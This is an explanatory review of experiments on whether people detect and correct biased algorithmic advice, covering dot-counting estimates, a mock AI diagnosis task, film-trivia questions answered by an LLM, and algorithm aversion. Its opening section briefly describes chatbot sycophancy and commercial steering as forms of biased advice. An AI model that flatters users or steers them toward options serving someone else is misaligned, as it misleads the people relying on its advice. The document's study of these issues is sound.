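# Can people detect when advice from an algorithm is biased?

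## What is biased advice, and why can its recipient often not check it?

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation, estimate or answer that software produces for a person who then makes the final decision. Doctors get it when choosing a treatment, judges when setting a sentence, and shoppers when asking a chatbot which laptop to buy. Because a person makes the decision, lawmakers and employers often treat that person as the safeguard, and expect them to notice biased advice and correct for it. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) dispute this assumption, which they find in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act, among other places.

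Biased advice is one kind of wrong advice. Nearly all estimates are off by some amount. Suppose two advisers each estimate four quantities whose true value is 1,000.

| Case | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 3 | 950 | 950 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 950 |
| Average size of the miss | 75 | 75 |
| Average error | 0 | −75 |

Both advisers typically miss by the same amount. Adviser A's errors are random and average out, so a shop that orders stock on A's figures ends up with the right total. Adviser B's errors are systematic. B's estimates are always too low, so the shop is 300 units short after four orders and the shortfall keeps growing. But B's errors are much easier to correct. Anyone who knows about the bias can add 75 to each estimate and will then miss by only 25, whereas no such adjustment exists for A. A bias is therefore worth detecting when that is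 possible.

How hard that is depends on the form the bias takes. A constant error, like B's, shows up as soon as someone sets the estimates beside the true values. An error that falls on one group of people is harder to see, because it only appears when someone compares the groups, and a manager who handles one applicant at a time may never make that comparison. With a political lean there may be no true value at all, and people disagree about where the middle lies. Commercial bias usually means steering, that is, advice shaped to move the user towards an option that serves someone else; the recommended product may be perfectly good, and the bias consists in the better one that never came up. Then there is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or praise the user beyond what the case deserves. Two users with opposite opinions get errors in opposite directions, so a researcher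 who averaged over all users could find no lean whatever, although each of them received an answer bent towards what they already thought. (Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, or LLMs, which are AI models trained on text.)

An algorithm can also be biased on some inputs and not on others. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) uses one that undercounts the dots in a picture when they cluster in the centre but estimates their number well when they are spread evenly.

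### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repair work is their typical case, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. A driver whose car runs again still does not know whether the garage replaced a worn part or one that would have lasted for years.

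The categories apply to qualities better than to whole products, and Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, refers to search qualities and experience qualities. Advice from software has some of each. Users can inspect its price and speed, and they can check a weather forecast the next day. But the user of a hiring program may never learn whether it ranks candidates fairly, since the rejected candidates work elsewhere. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point to this missing counterfactual in the choice of employees and dating partners, and add that the accuracy of many financial, geopolitical and environmental forecasts only becomes known years later. People also ask for advice on matters they cannot judge well themselves, so they are poorly equipped to check the answer.

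*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market in which customers cannot assess the service they need, either before or after buying it, and shows that such a market has no fraud-free equilibrium. Algorithmic advice is only partly similar, because in the classic account of credence goods the seller can judge the quality and the buyer cannot. Biermann and colleagues deliberately leave open whether an algorithm's developer can judge its advice, and the developer may often know no more than the user. In that case, the advice can remain biased without anyone committing fraud.

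Advice becomes less like a credence good and more like an experience good when the user gets feedback after deciding, meaning the right answer or the outcome.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments on advice follow one pattern, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant makes a first estimate, then sees the advice, then gives a revised estimate, usually with a bonus for accuracy. Researchers summarise the result as the weight on advice:

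weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, a person might guess that a photograph of a crowd shows 2,000 people, receive advice of 1,400, and revise the guess to 1,700. The weight is (1,700 − 2,000) / (1,400 − 2,000) = 0.5, so this person moved halfway towards the advice. A weight of 0 means that the guess didn't change, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted the advice. According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move 30–35% of the way towards other people's advice, although they would be more accurate if they moved halfway towards the estimate of a single randomly chosen person.

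When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, drop such cases. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are a bigger problem for studying bias. Suppose the crowd really numbers 2,000, the advice is 1,400 as before, and a participant whose first guess was 1,200 works out that the advice is always too low. She revises to 1,900, so her weight on advice is 700 / 200 = 3.5. Logg and colleagues set every value above 1 to 1, which would make her look like someone who copied the advice. Bogert and colleagues exclude values above 2. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, restrict their main analysis to values between 0 and 1, and about a tenth of their observations fall outside that range. These are reasonable ways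 to deal with careless answers, but they would also hide the participants who recognized a bias and corrected for it.

### Noticing, identifying, discounting and correcting

"Detecting" a bias can mean at least four things. People notice a bias if they report, or show by their behaviour, that the advice is skewed. They identify it if they correctly say which way the advice is skewed or which items it favours. They discount it if they give the advice less influence on their decision, and they correct for it if their decision ends up more accurate or fairer despite the bias. A person can quite easily do one of these without going on to the next, and some arithmetic shows why.

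If a person puts weight w on the advice, the error of the revised estimate is

(1 − w) × own error + w × error of the advice.

In the same example, with a crowd of 2,000 and advice of 1,400, the advice is 600 too low. Someone who first guessed 2,300 is 300 too high, and giving the advice a weight of one third brings the answer to exactly 2,000. Someone who first guessed 1,900 does best to ignore the advice. Someone who first guessed 1,000 should adopt it completely, because that guess is even further from the truth. If that person becomes suspicious and discounts the advice, the answer gets worse. To do better than 1,400, she would have to know roughly how large the bias is and add it back.

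Biermann and colleagues also conclude from their own data that a person must recognise that a bias exists, assess its size and direction, and judge her own performance against the algorithm's. This is difficult for someone who wanted help with the task.

People may also discount advice that is not biased. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 lay people. The professionals put little weight on any advice, human or algorithmic, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. A researcher who measured only how much weight the professionals put on advice might have wrongly concluded that they were vigilant.

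### False alarms

Measuring whether people detect biased advice requires a comparison group that receives accurate advice. Suppose that 120 of 200 people who receive biased advice call it skewed, and 110 of another 200 who receive accurate advice also call it skewed. The second group's complaints are false alarms. The bias then accounts for only five percentage points of the first group's 60 per cent, and the rest is general distrust. If only 20 people in the second group had complained, the same 60 per cent would be impressive. A study in which all the advice is biased cannot distinguish these two cases, because a participant who calls everything biased would get a perfect score.

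Behaviour also has to be compared with what people do when the advice is unbiased, either in an otherwise identical group or on an otherwise identical set of questions. People ordinarily give advice from others a weight of about 0.3, so a weight of 0.3 on biased advice is not by itself a sign of caution.

Bogert and colleagues included such a comparison in their third experiment. Participants estimated the size of crowds in photographs with the help of advice, half of which was correct and half 100% too high. They put about 0.11 less weight on the bad advice than on the correct advice when it was labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people, and about 0.145 less when it was labelled as an algorithm's. So people do discount bad advice somewhat, and in this task they discounted it slightly more when they were told it came from an algorithm. But doubling the true number is a crude error, and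 participants also saw accurate advice, which users of consistently biased software do not. The experiment also measured how much participants discounted the advice, not whether they could tell that the bad estimates were too high.

### Why a steady gap does not show who is wrong

Biermann and colleagues suggest that recipients without feedback could still detect a constant bias, such as a recommendation that is consistently too low, by comparing the advice with their own estimates over many rounds.

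If a person makes 16 estimates that exceed the adviser's by 600 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 400 across rounds, the standard error of the average difference is 400 / √16 = 100. The average difference is then six standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 390 to 810. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the person's estimates and the adviser's differ systematically.

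But each estimate is the true value plus an error, and subtraction removes the true value:

average gap = own average error − adviser's average error = 600.

The gap of 600 gives one equation with two unknowns, the person's bias and the adviser's. The adviser may be 600 too low while the person is right on average, or the person may be 600 too high while the adviser is right. The adviser may be 300 too low and the person 300 too high, or both may be too high, the person by 900 and the adviser by 300. More rounds would not distinguish these cases. After 1,600 rounds, the standard error would be 10, so the person would know the size of the gap almost exactly but still not know how much of it came from each bias.

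To tell how much of the gap between her guesses and the algorithm's comes from each, a person needs outside information, such as the right answer, an account of how the adviser works, or a third source with no reason to share either error. Without it, she has to rely on what she believed beforehand. Suppose she thinks that her own average error could easily be large (a standard deviation of 900 around zero) and the algorithm's is probably small (a standard deviation of 300). If she reasons by Bayes' rule, with normal distributions and the gap taken as exact, she attributes 900² / (900² + 300²) = 90% of the gap to herself. She concludes that she guesses about 540 too high and that the algorithm guesses about 60 too low. With the two standard deviations swapped, she would attribute 540 to the algorithm. Neither conclusion is irrational, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

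### What people assume before they have evidence

People's initial beliefs about algorithms therefore matter. Logg and colleagues tested this by changing only the label on the advice. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then read the advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end at 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the other. In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, and 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, while 66% chose an algorithm's over their own.

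Participants in these experiments had not yet received any feedback on performance, and trust can fall once people see an algorithm make mistakes. The advice in the photograph task was also very good, so relying on it made people more accurate. The experiments show that people start out favouring algorithms, but they do not test whether this changes when the advice is bad.

Hanaki and colleagues come closer to that. They asked 311 students in Osaka to forecast share prices from charts and to state the most they would pay for advice, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each student could buy from only one source. On average, students would pay up to 4.97 for an algorithm's forecasts, 4.21 for the average forecast of certified financial analysts and 3.02 for that of fellow students. The algorithm's forecasts were the worst, and buyers would on average have lost out at any price above zero.

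But the evidence for the algorithm's lead over the analysts is weak (p = 0.095), and a second experiment with 201 participants in February 2026 did not reproduce it. In the first round, with the same descriptions of the sources, participants offered 3.03 for the algorithm and 3.75 for the experts. They kept overpaying over 20 rounds, especially for the algorithm, despite detailed feedback after each round. The safer reading is that people think an algorithm is roughly as good as an expert and better than someone like themselves, and that they keep believing this for longer than the algorithm's record justifies.

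People might well think an algorithm is impartial even if it makes mistakes, since a poor forecast is not necessarily a biased one. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found suggestive evidence of this in experiments on repeated policy advice. People distrusted experts whose advice stayed the same, because they saw consistency as a sign of bias, but were much more willing to comply when the adviser was an algorithm. If this also holds for other kinds of advice, people may be less suspicious of software that always errs in the same direction than of a human adviser who does the same.

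## Do people notice when advice is always wrong in the same way?

In December 2021, Biermann and colleagues repeatedly gave people advice that erred in one direction, to see what they would do with it. They recruited 1,565 people in the United States through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk and asked them to estimate the number of dots in a picture. They reported the experiment in the 2022 paper on credence goods and in a longer, more cautious version dated February 2025.

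### The dot-guessing task

Each picture held between 942 and 3,084 blue dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds participants had. Participants guessed the number of dots, saw the same picture again with the algorithm's estimate, and then made a second guess. They did this for 16 rounds, with a new picture each time.

The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas of the picture and scaled the average up to the whole picture. This method is sensible when the dots are spread evenly, but here they clustered towards the centre and the algorithm sampled only the edges. Suppose a picture has 100 equal squares and 2,000 dots, an average of 20 per square. If three squares at the edge hold 8, 10 and 12 dots, the algorithm multiplies their average of 10 by 100 and estimates 1,000. The numbers will differ in the next picture, but the estimate will again be too low for the same reason.

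Participants got 90 cents for taking part, plus up to 15 cents for each guess, whether first or revised. They lost 0.02 cents of that for every dot they were off by, so a guess that missed by 750 dots or more earned nothing. Someone with 32 perfect guesses would have earned $4.80 on top of the 90 cents. The average participant spent a little over 14 minutes on the task and earned $2.33 in total.

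In the main part of the experiment, Biermann and colleagues randomly divided 1,263 people into four groups, who all saw the same pictures and estimates. One group got no further information. An explanation group also saw the three sampled areas drawn as boxes on the picture, and read that the algorithm counted the dots in the boxes and projected the total from them. They were not told that the estimates were too low, but they could work it out by comparing the boxes with the crowded centre. A feedback group learned the true number of dots after every round. The last group got both the explanation and the feedback.

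Participants could type any number, and some typed enormous ones. To keep these from dominating the averages, Biermann and colleagues measured the distance between two numbers as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of their ratio. On this scale, guesses of 1,000 and 4,000 are both 0.69 from 2,000, because each is off by a factor of two.

| Group | People | First guess to algorithm | Revised guess to algorithm | Revised guess to truth | Typical factor of error |
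|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 324 | 0.68 | 0.426 | 0.897 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 314 | 0.76 | 0.842 | 1.258 | 3.5 |
| Feedback | 312 | 0.82 | 0.711 | 0.479 | 1.6 |
| Both | 313 | 0.89 | 0.969 | 0.792 | 2.2 |

The first-guess column is the average of the single-round figures. The last column shows the distance from the truth converted back into a ratio. A factor of 2.5 means that, for a picture with 2,000 dots, the typical guess was as far off as 800 or 5,000 would be.

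These averages also limit how wrong the algorithm could have been. On this scale, its distance from the truth must lie between the difference and the sum of a group's distances to the truth and to the algorithm. The no-information group gives a minimum of 0.897 − 0.426 = 0.471, and the feedback group gives a maximum of 0.479 + 0.711 = 1.190. So the algorithm's estimates were typically too low by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.3. An error that large is worth noticing, but people who have just guessed the number of dots in a cloud might well attribute it to their own poor estimating.

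### Did the people without information fail to notice?

In the no-information group, revised guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's estimates than first guesses were in all 16 rounds, significantly so in 15. Biermann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that, in their setting, people "cannot verify the algorithm's quality". Revised guesses never drifted upwards over time, away from the estimates, as they would have if participants had spotted the bias by comparing the estimates with their own guesses and had acted on it.

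The result is good evidence that people in this group did not correct for the bias, but much weaker evidence that they did not notice it, because nobody asked them. Some participants did notice. In comments at the end of the experiment, one wrote, "I thought the algorithm consistently underestimated the number of dots", and another distrusted it because its numbers seemed too low. Others missed the bias or got it backwards ("I figured that it was overestimating"). The comments were voluntary and Biermann and colleagues give only examples, so we can't tell how common each view was. They also looked at how many people copied the algorithm's number exactly and how many ignored it, and by those measures trust fell over the rounds in every group, including this one.

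Following the algorithm was not obviously a mistake either. In 14 of the 16 rounds, its estimate was closer to the truth than this group's first guesses were on average. Moving towards an estimate that is too low still improves a guess that was further off, so only people whose first guess lay between the estimate and the truth were sure to lose by doing so. In the 2022 paper, Biermann and colleagues point out that even participants who had no reason to follow the algorithm, because their first guess was already closer to the truth, failed to judge it correctly. That is the better evidence for their view, because following the algorithm cost these people money. But without the right answers, they could not know that their first guesses were closer.

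People can't tell from a steady gap between their guesses and the algorithm's which of the two is wrong, and in this experiment the gap also shrank. First guesses varied widely in the opening round. In round two they clustered around the number the algorithm had given in round one, and this pattern continued. The average distance between first guess and estimate was 1.29 in the first round, a factor of about 3.6. In each of the last six rounds it was between 0.46 and 0.68, a factor of two or less. Participants were comparing the algorithm with guesses it had already pulled down, so it would have seemed to agree with them more as the rounds went on.

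So this group discounted the advice only a little and hardly corrected it, and the experiment doesn't show how many people noticed the bias. It also had no otherwise identical group with an unbiased algorithm for comparison.

### The explanation made people leave the algorithm, and some of them left it in the wrong direction

The explanation clearly changed how people used the advice. In the first two rounds, the explanation group still moved closer to the algorithm's estimate after seeing it. In round three, the distance between their answers and the estimate hardly changed, and from round four onwards it grew every time. In round 15, for example, the distance was 0.59 before they saw the estimate and 0.82 after. The average participant apparently had to see the boxes several times before the boxes made a difference.

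Biermann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people could detect the bias but not correct it, because they understood that the estimate was too low but had no better number to replace it with. This is plausible. The boxes show that the algorithm misses the dense centre, but finding the right answer still requires judging how much denser the centre is, which is about as hard as the original task. Participants could have made a modest correction by treating the estimate as a lower bound, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

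However, the measure of distance is the same in both directions. A person who sees that an estimate of 1,000 is too low and answers 2,000 moves 0.69 away from it, and so does a person who answers 500. Many guesses in the explanation groups were far too low. Across all four groups, 1,294 of the 20,208 revised guesses (6.4%) were below 100, although no picture had fewer than 942 dots. Every group had guesses of exactly zero, but they were considerably more common among people who had seen the explanation, and only these people's guesses had a second cluster between about 10 and 100.

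On a logarithmic scale, a few such guesses have a large effect on the average. Answering 50 for a picture with 2,000 dots counts as a distance of 3.7 from the truth. If one guess in ten were like that, the average distance would rise from 0.90 to 1.18 with no change in the other nine. The average distance from the algorithm's advice would also rise, which would look like healthy scepticism.

Biermann and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the guesses below 100. The explanation still made people follow the algorithm less, but its effect was now the weakest of the three treatments, whereas before it had been stronger than the effect of feedback. The explanation group was still worse at guessing than the group with no information, but by much less than before, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They acknowledge that the cut-off at 100 is arbitrary,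 and a slightly different one could have made this difference non-significant.

The experiment can't establish why some people guessed so low, and Biermann and colleagues don't claim that it does. These people might have typed nonsense because the explanation annoyed them, but then one would expect zeros to become more common as the annoyance built up, and they became rarer. Perhaps some hoped to skip to an easier task. Others may have thought they should count only the dots inside the boxes, but their guesses were mostly lower than that number too. Guesses of the average number of dots per box would fit the figures, but people would have to have read the instructions closely and still misunderstood them badly.

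Biermann and colleagues changed their conclusions between the 2022 and 2025 versions. In the 2022 abstract, they report that the explanation helps participants recognise the bias but "remarkably decreases" their performance. In 2025, they claim that it does not improve performance and may hurt it. They also moved the argument that algorithmic advice is a credence good, which gave the first version its title, to an appendix, where they warn that such results depend heavily on the task. The later wording is the one to rely on. In both versions, an accurate explanation of how the algorithm worked, which plainly showed its flaw, did not lead people to better answers.

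### Feedback gave people something better than the algorithm

People who learned the true number after each round did far better, with a typical error of a factor of 1.6. Their revised guesses moved further from the algorithm's estimate after they had seen just one right answer. The distance rose from 0.44 in round one to 1.52 in round two, whereas in the group without this information it only rose from 0.59 to 0.88.

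Some of these people had surely discovered the bias, but the true number also gave them a new starting point. People were bad at judging how many dots a picture contains but rather good at judging whether it contains more or fewer than the last one, and by how much. Someone who knows that the previous picture had 1,500 dots, and thinks the new one looks a third fuller, can answer 2,000 without considering the algorithm. This group's first guesses beat the algorithm in 14 of 16 rounds, the reverse of what happened without feedback. Biermann and colleagues say that separating learning about the algorithm from having a good benchmark would require a further group with feedback and no algorithm.

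Adding the explanation to the feedback cancelled the benefit. The combined group's typical error was a factor of 2.2, statistically indistinguishable from the 2.5 of people who got no help, even though the combined group strayed furthest from the algorithm. Judging vigilance by how little people follow biased advice would rank the combined group first and the feedback group third, although the feedback group gave by far the best answers.

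### When the same algorithm is sometimes right

The remaining 302 participants received both the explanation and the feedback, and saw two kinds of pictures. In odd-numbered rounds, the dots clustered in the centre, as before, and the algorithm undercounted them. In even-numbered rounds, the dots were spread evenly, so the edges were representative of the whole picture and the algorithm's estimate was accurate.

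Participants who got good advice in even rounds and bad advice in odd rounds revised their guesses to be closer to the algorithm's in the good rounds than in the bad ones. In the bad rounds, their guesses were about as far from the algorithm's as those of the combined group, who never saw it do well, so seeing good advice in even rounds did not make them trust the bad advice more. Biermann and colleagues take this as some evidence that people can adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice. Earlier research had found that people tend to abandon an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. Biermann and colleagues suggest that their participants kept relying on it because they could understand when and why it went wrong.

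That may be right, but distance from the estimate is a poor measure of reliance here. A participant who ignores the algorithm and answers 1,900 whenever there are 2,000 dots would be 0.05 away from an accurate estimate of 2,000 in an even round, but 0.64 away from an estimate of 1,000 in an odd round. She would seem to trust good advice and reject bad advice, even though she used neither. Everyone in this group received feedback, which makes people's own guesses more accurate, so some of the difference probably arose in this way. The weight on advice would have been a better test because it takes the first guess into account.

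### An error that anyone could see

Participants in the dot experiment had good reason to miss the bias, because they could not count the dots. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, removed this difficulty by giving people a simple rule. Participants used it to diagnose an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from pictures of invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones and negative otherwise; for the other half, the rule was reversed. Everyone practised until they could apply the rule.

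The samples had dark and light cells in a ratio of 80 to 20, 70 to 30 or 60 to 40, in either direction. A supposed AI labelled each one "positive" or "negative" above the picture. In the first experiment, it labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly. The ten it got wrong all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones (or the reverse, for people who had learned the opposite rule). None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so that people had time to build up some trust.

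People could catch the mistake without medical knowledge. Those who worked without the AI classified these samples correctly more than nine times out of ten, and those with the AI only had to look at the picture as well as the label. The table shows the share of wrong answers on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with AI (85 people) | 22% with AI | – |
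| 1, without AI (84) | 7% unaided | – |
| 2, AI first (100) | 35% with AI | 18% unaided |
| 2, never AI (99) | 6% unaided | 5% unaided |
| 3, AI first (98) | 37% with AI | 33% unaided |
| 3, AI second (99) | 7% unaided | 37% with AI |

The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and those in the other two came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. In every experiment, people made at least three times as many errors with the AI as without it on the samples where the AI was wrong. On the other samples, they made almost no errors with or without it.

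People also rejected the wrong label most of the time. They followed it on about two samples in ten in the first experiment and on between three and four in ten in the later ones. Individuals differed widely. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 3.2 errors around an average of 2.2, which suggests that a minority copied the AI regularly and a larger number rarely or never did. In the first two experiments, people who made more of these errors also thought the AI was more helpful and more accurate. This connection was absent in the third, where the instructions and screens stressed when the AI was on and when it was off.

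In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, people followed the second five faulty labels more often than the first five. Vicente and Matute suggest fatigue, habit and growing trust as possible causes. The coloured label was also much easier to read than a grid of 2,500 cells, and it was right on most samples, so someone who stopped looking at the grid would seldom have had a reason to start again.

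### People who noticed still followed

Unlike Biermann and colleagues, Vicente and Matute asked participants whether they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. At the end of the second experiment, 58% of those who had worked with the AI said they had. In the third experiment, 80.7% said so.

Nobody worked with an AI that was always right, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The question may also have led participants to think that there was something to find. They weren't asked which samples the AI got wrong, so a yes could have come from someone who had seen one or two mistakes or from someone who had worked out that the AI failed on every sample of a certain kind.

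Even so, the third experiment allows a rough calculation. While they had the AI, participants answered wrongly on 37% of the faulty samples, and 19.3% of participants reported no mistakes by the AI. If these people had all followed the AI every time, they would account for 19 of the 37 percentage points. The other 18 would come from the 80.7% who did report mistakes, so this group got at least 22% of the faulty samples wrong (18 / 0.807), compared with 7% without the AI. Some of them may have noticed the mistakes only towards the end, after making most of their errors, but as a group their error rate was still at least about three times the rate without the AI.

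The second experiment does not support the same conclusion. In it, 42% of participants noticed nothing and 35% of answers were wrong, so all the wrong answers could have come from people who noticed nothing, and noticing could have fully protected the rest.

### Repeating the error without the AI

After 60 samples with the AI, participants in the second experiment classified another 25 without it. They still got 18% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 5% among people who had never had the AI. The carry-over was stronger in the third experiment, where the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off. That drop was not statistically significant.

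Vicente and Matute also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule does not cover and the AI had never labelled. People who had worked with the AI put more of these samples into the category it had wrongly favoured. They averaged 2.9 out of five in the second experiment, compared with 2.2 for the others, and 3.7 compared with 2.7 in the third.

One explanation is that people who have relied on a machine need time to start paying attention again. Vicente and Matute think people also learned the error, because otherwise the errors should have faded during the unaided phase, and because attention alone doesn't explain why people's judgments of the even samples shifted toward the AI's mistake. A shift in where people set the boundary between positive and negative would account for most of the pattern. The rule puts the boundary at 50% dark cells. Someone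 who has repeatedly seen an AI call samples with 40% dark cells positive may move it below 40%. They would then call an even sample positive too, but still call a sample with 30% negative, and people did continue to get the 30% samples right at least 95% of the time.

If so, some participants no longer had a correct standard against which to notice the bias, a milder version of what happened in the dot experiment, where people's own first guesses also drifted towards the algorithm's. But the test came immediately after the phase with the AI, so an effect that lasts for the next 25 or 40 pictures is not evidence of the long-term influence that Vicente and Matute write about.

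They had expected that practising without the AI first would protect people. It did not. The group that began unaided classified 40 samples on their own and got 93% of the critical ones right, so they had demonstrably mastered the task. Then the AI came on, and their error rate on these samples jumped from 7% to 37%, exactly the rate of the people who had started with it. Being able to do the task was evidently not the problem. They stopped doing it once a label was there to do it for them. (Later studies have added warnings to this mock diagnosis, with results that belong to the discussion of remedies.)

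We don't know how far these results apply to hospitals. The participants were students and Prolific users, not doctors, no patient depended on their answers, and judging sixty similar grids is tedious. A radiologist has more at stake, knows more, and rarely has a rule as simple as "more dark than light" to check the software against.

### Answering when it would be better not to

Participants in both the dot task and the diagnosis task had to give an answer. In real life people can also decline to answer, which is often the wisest response to advice they can't check. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people this option in five experiments, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, according to the company news site IBM Think.

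Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Such details seldom appear in the texts language models learn from, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Its advice was reliably bad and sounded plausible, but it was not systematically biased like the advice in the dot experiment, because its errors did not lean in any particular direction.

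In the first experiment, half of the 314 participants could consult the model for each question. Those who couldn't declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could. Because the live model sometimes failed to respond, Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time, participants declined 44% of the questions without access to the answers and 3% with it.

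In these two experiments, wrong answers had no penalty and copying the model's reply was almost as easy as typing "I don't know", so participants could have copied it without believing it. The other three experiments therefore included groups who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared on the screen automatically.

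| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

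When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell by more than half among people with access to the model. The model must have displaced right answers that people would otherwise have given, because the share would have stayed the same if it had only filled gaps in their knowledge with wrong answers. People with access to the model also felt much surer of themselves. In the second experiment, which asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each question, their average without money at stake was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for people on their own.

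Having money at stake helped a little. People with access to the model asked it less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, in the third experiment) and were right more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI's presence would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Even with money at stake, people answered far more often than they should have. Under the payment rule, answering is only worthwhile for someone who has a better than even chance of being right. In the fourth experiment, people who saw the AI's answers and had money at stake were right on 14% of the questions, declined 7% and were wrong on 79%. They lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than one cent for people without the AI.

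Capraro told IBM Think that this "looked less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". The paper contrasts it with the usual finding that people move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. The two results are not fully comparable, because participants gave no answer of their own before they saw the model's, so the weight they put on it cannot be calculated. There is also no midpoint between answers such as a red uniform and a blue one, and a person with no idea of the answer has nothing to average the advice with.

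Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that taking the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether trust is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe at the time, and the participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the vehicle question but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to those models would have had decent grounds to expect a correct answer about a well-known film. It is harder to defend the jump in confidence to 76 out of 100 after a single unchecked reply, or the readiness to bet money on it. We don't know how accurate the participants thought the model was, or whether those who overrode it had looked the answer up elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues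 have not yet tested whether refusals fall as sharply when the advice is usually right.

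## Does seeing the right answer afterwards reveal the bias?

In the dot-guessing experiment, people who learned the true number after every round gave by far the best answers, though perhaps only because each true number gave them a reference point for the next picture. Feedback can also expose the bias itself. In the earlier example of a crowd of 2,000, suppose the guesser first says 2,300 and the advice is 1,400. When she learns the true number, she can see that the advice was 600 too low and her own guess 300 too high. Over several rounds she can average the advice's errors and her own separately, and a few rounds are enough to reveal a bias that is large compared with the noise.

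To tell whether people have learned about the adviser or only gained a reference point, researchers need a group that gets feedback but no advice, as Biermann and colleagues note. Suppose that people missed the true number by these amounts on average:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 700 | 300 |
| Biased advice | 600 | 250 |

Feedback improves the answers of people with an adviser by 350 and the answers of people without one by 400. People with an adviser could therefore have improved without learning anything about the advice. If feedback had only reduced the error to 650 for people without an adviser, learning about the adviser would be the more likely explanation for the other group's improvement. Researchers can also ask participants whether the advice tends to be too high or too low.

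### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined separately what people learn from an algorithm's errors and what they learn from their own. In the first of its five experiments, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They had to forecast how successful real students had been, as a percentile among their classmates, from eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same facts.

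The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers. A third group saw both its own forecasts and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

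In every group, the model would have earned people more than their own forecasts, with an average of $1.78 compared with $1.38. But people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than they did. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. These estimates show what the participants had learned. The actual rates can be calculated from the bonuses, since each forecast that accurate earned a dollar.

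| Forecasts seen in practice | Estimated hits, model | Estimated hits, self |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% |
| Own | 48% | 27% |
| Model's | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

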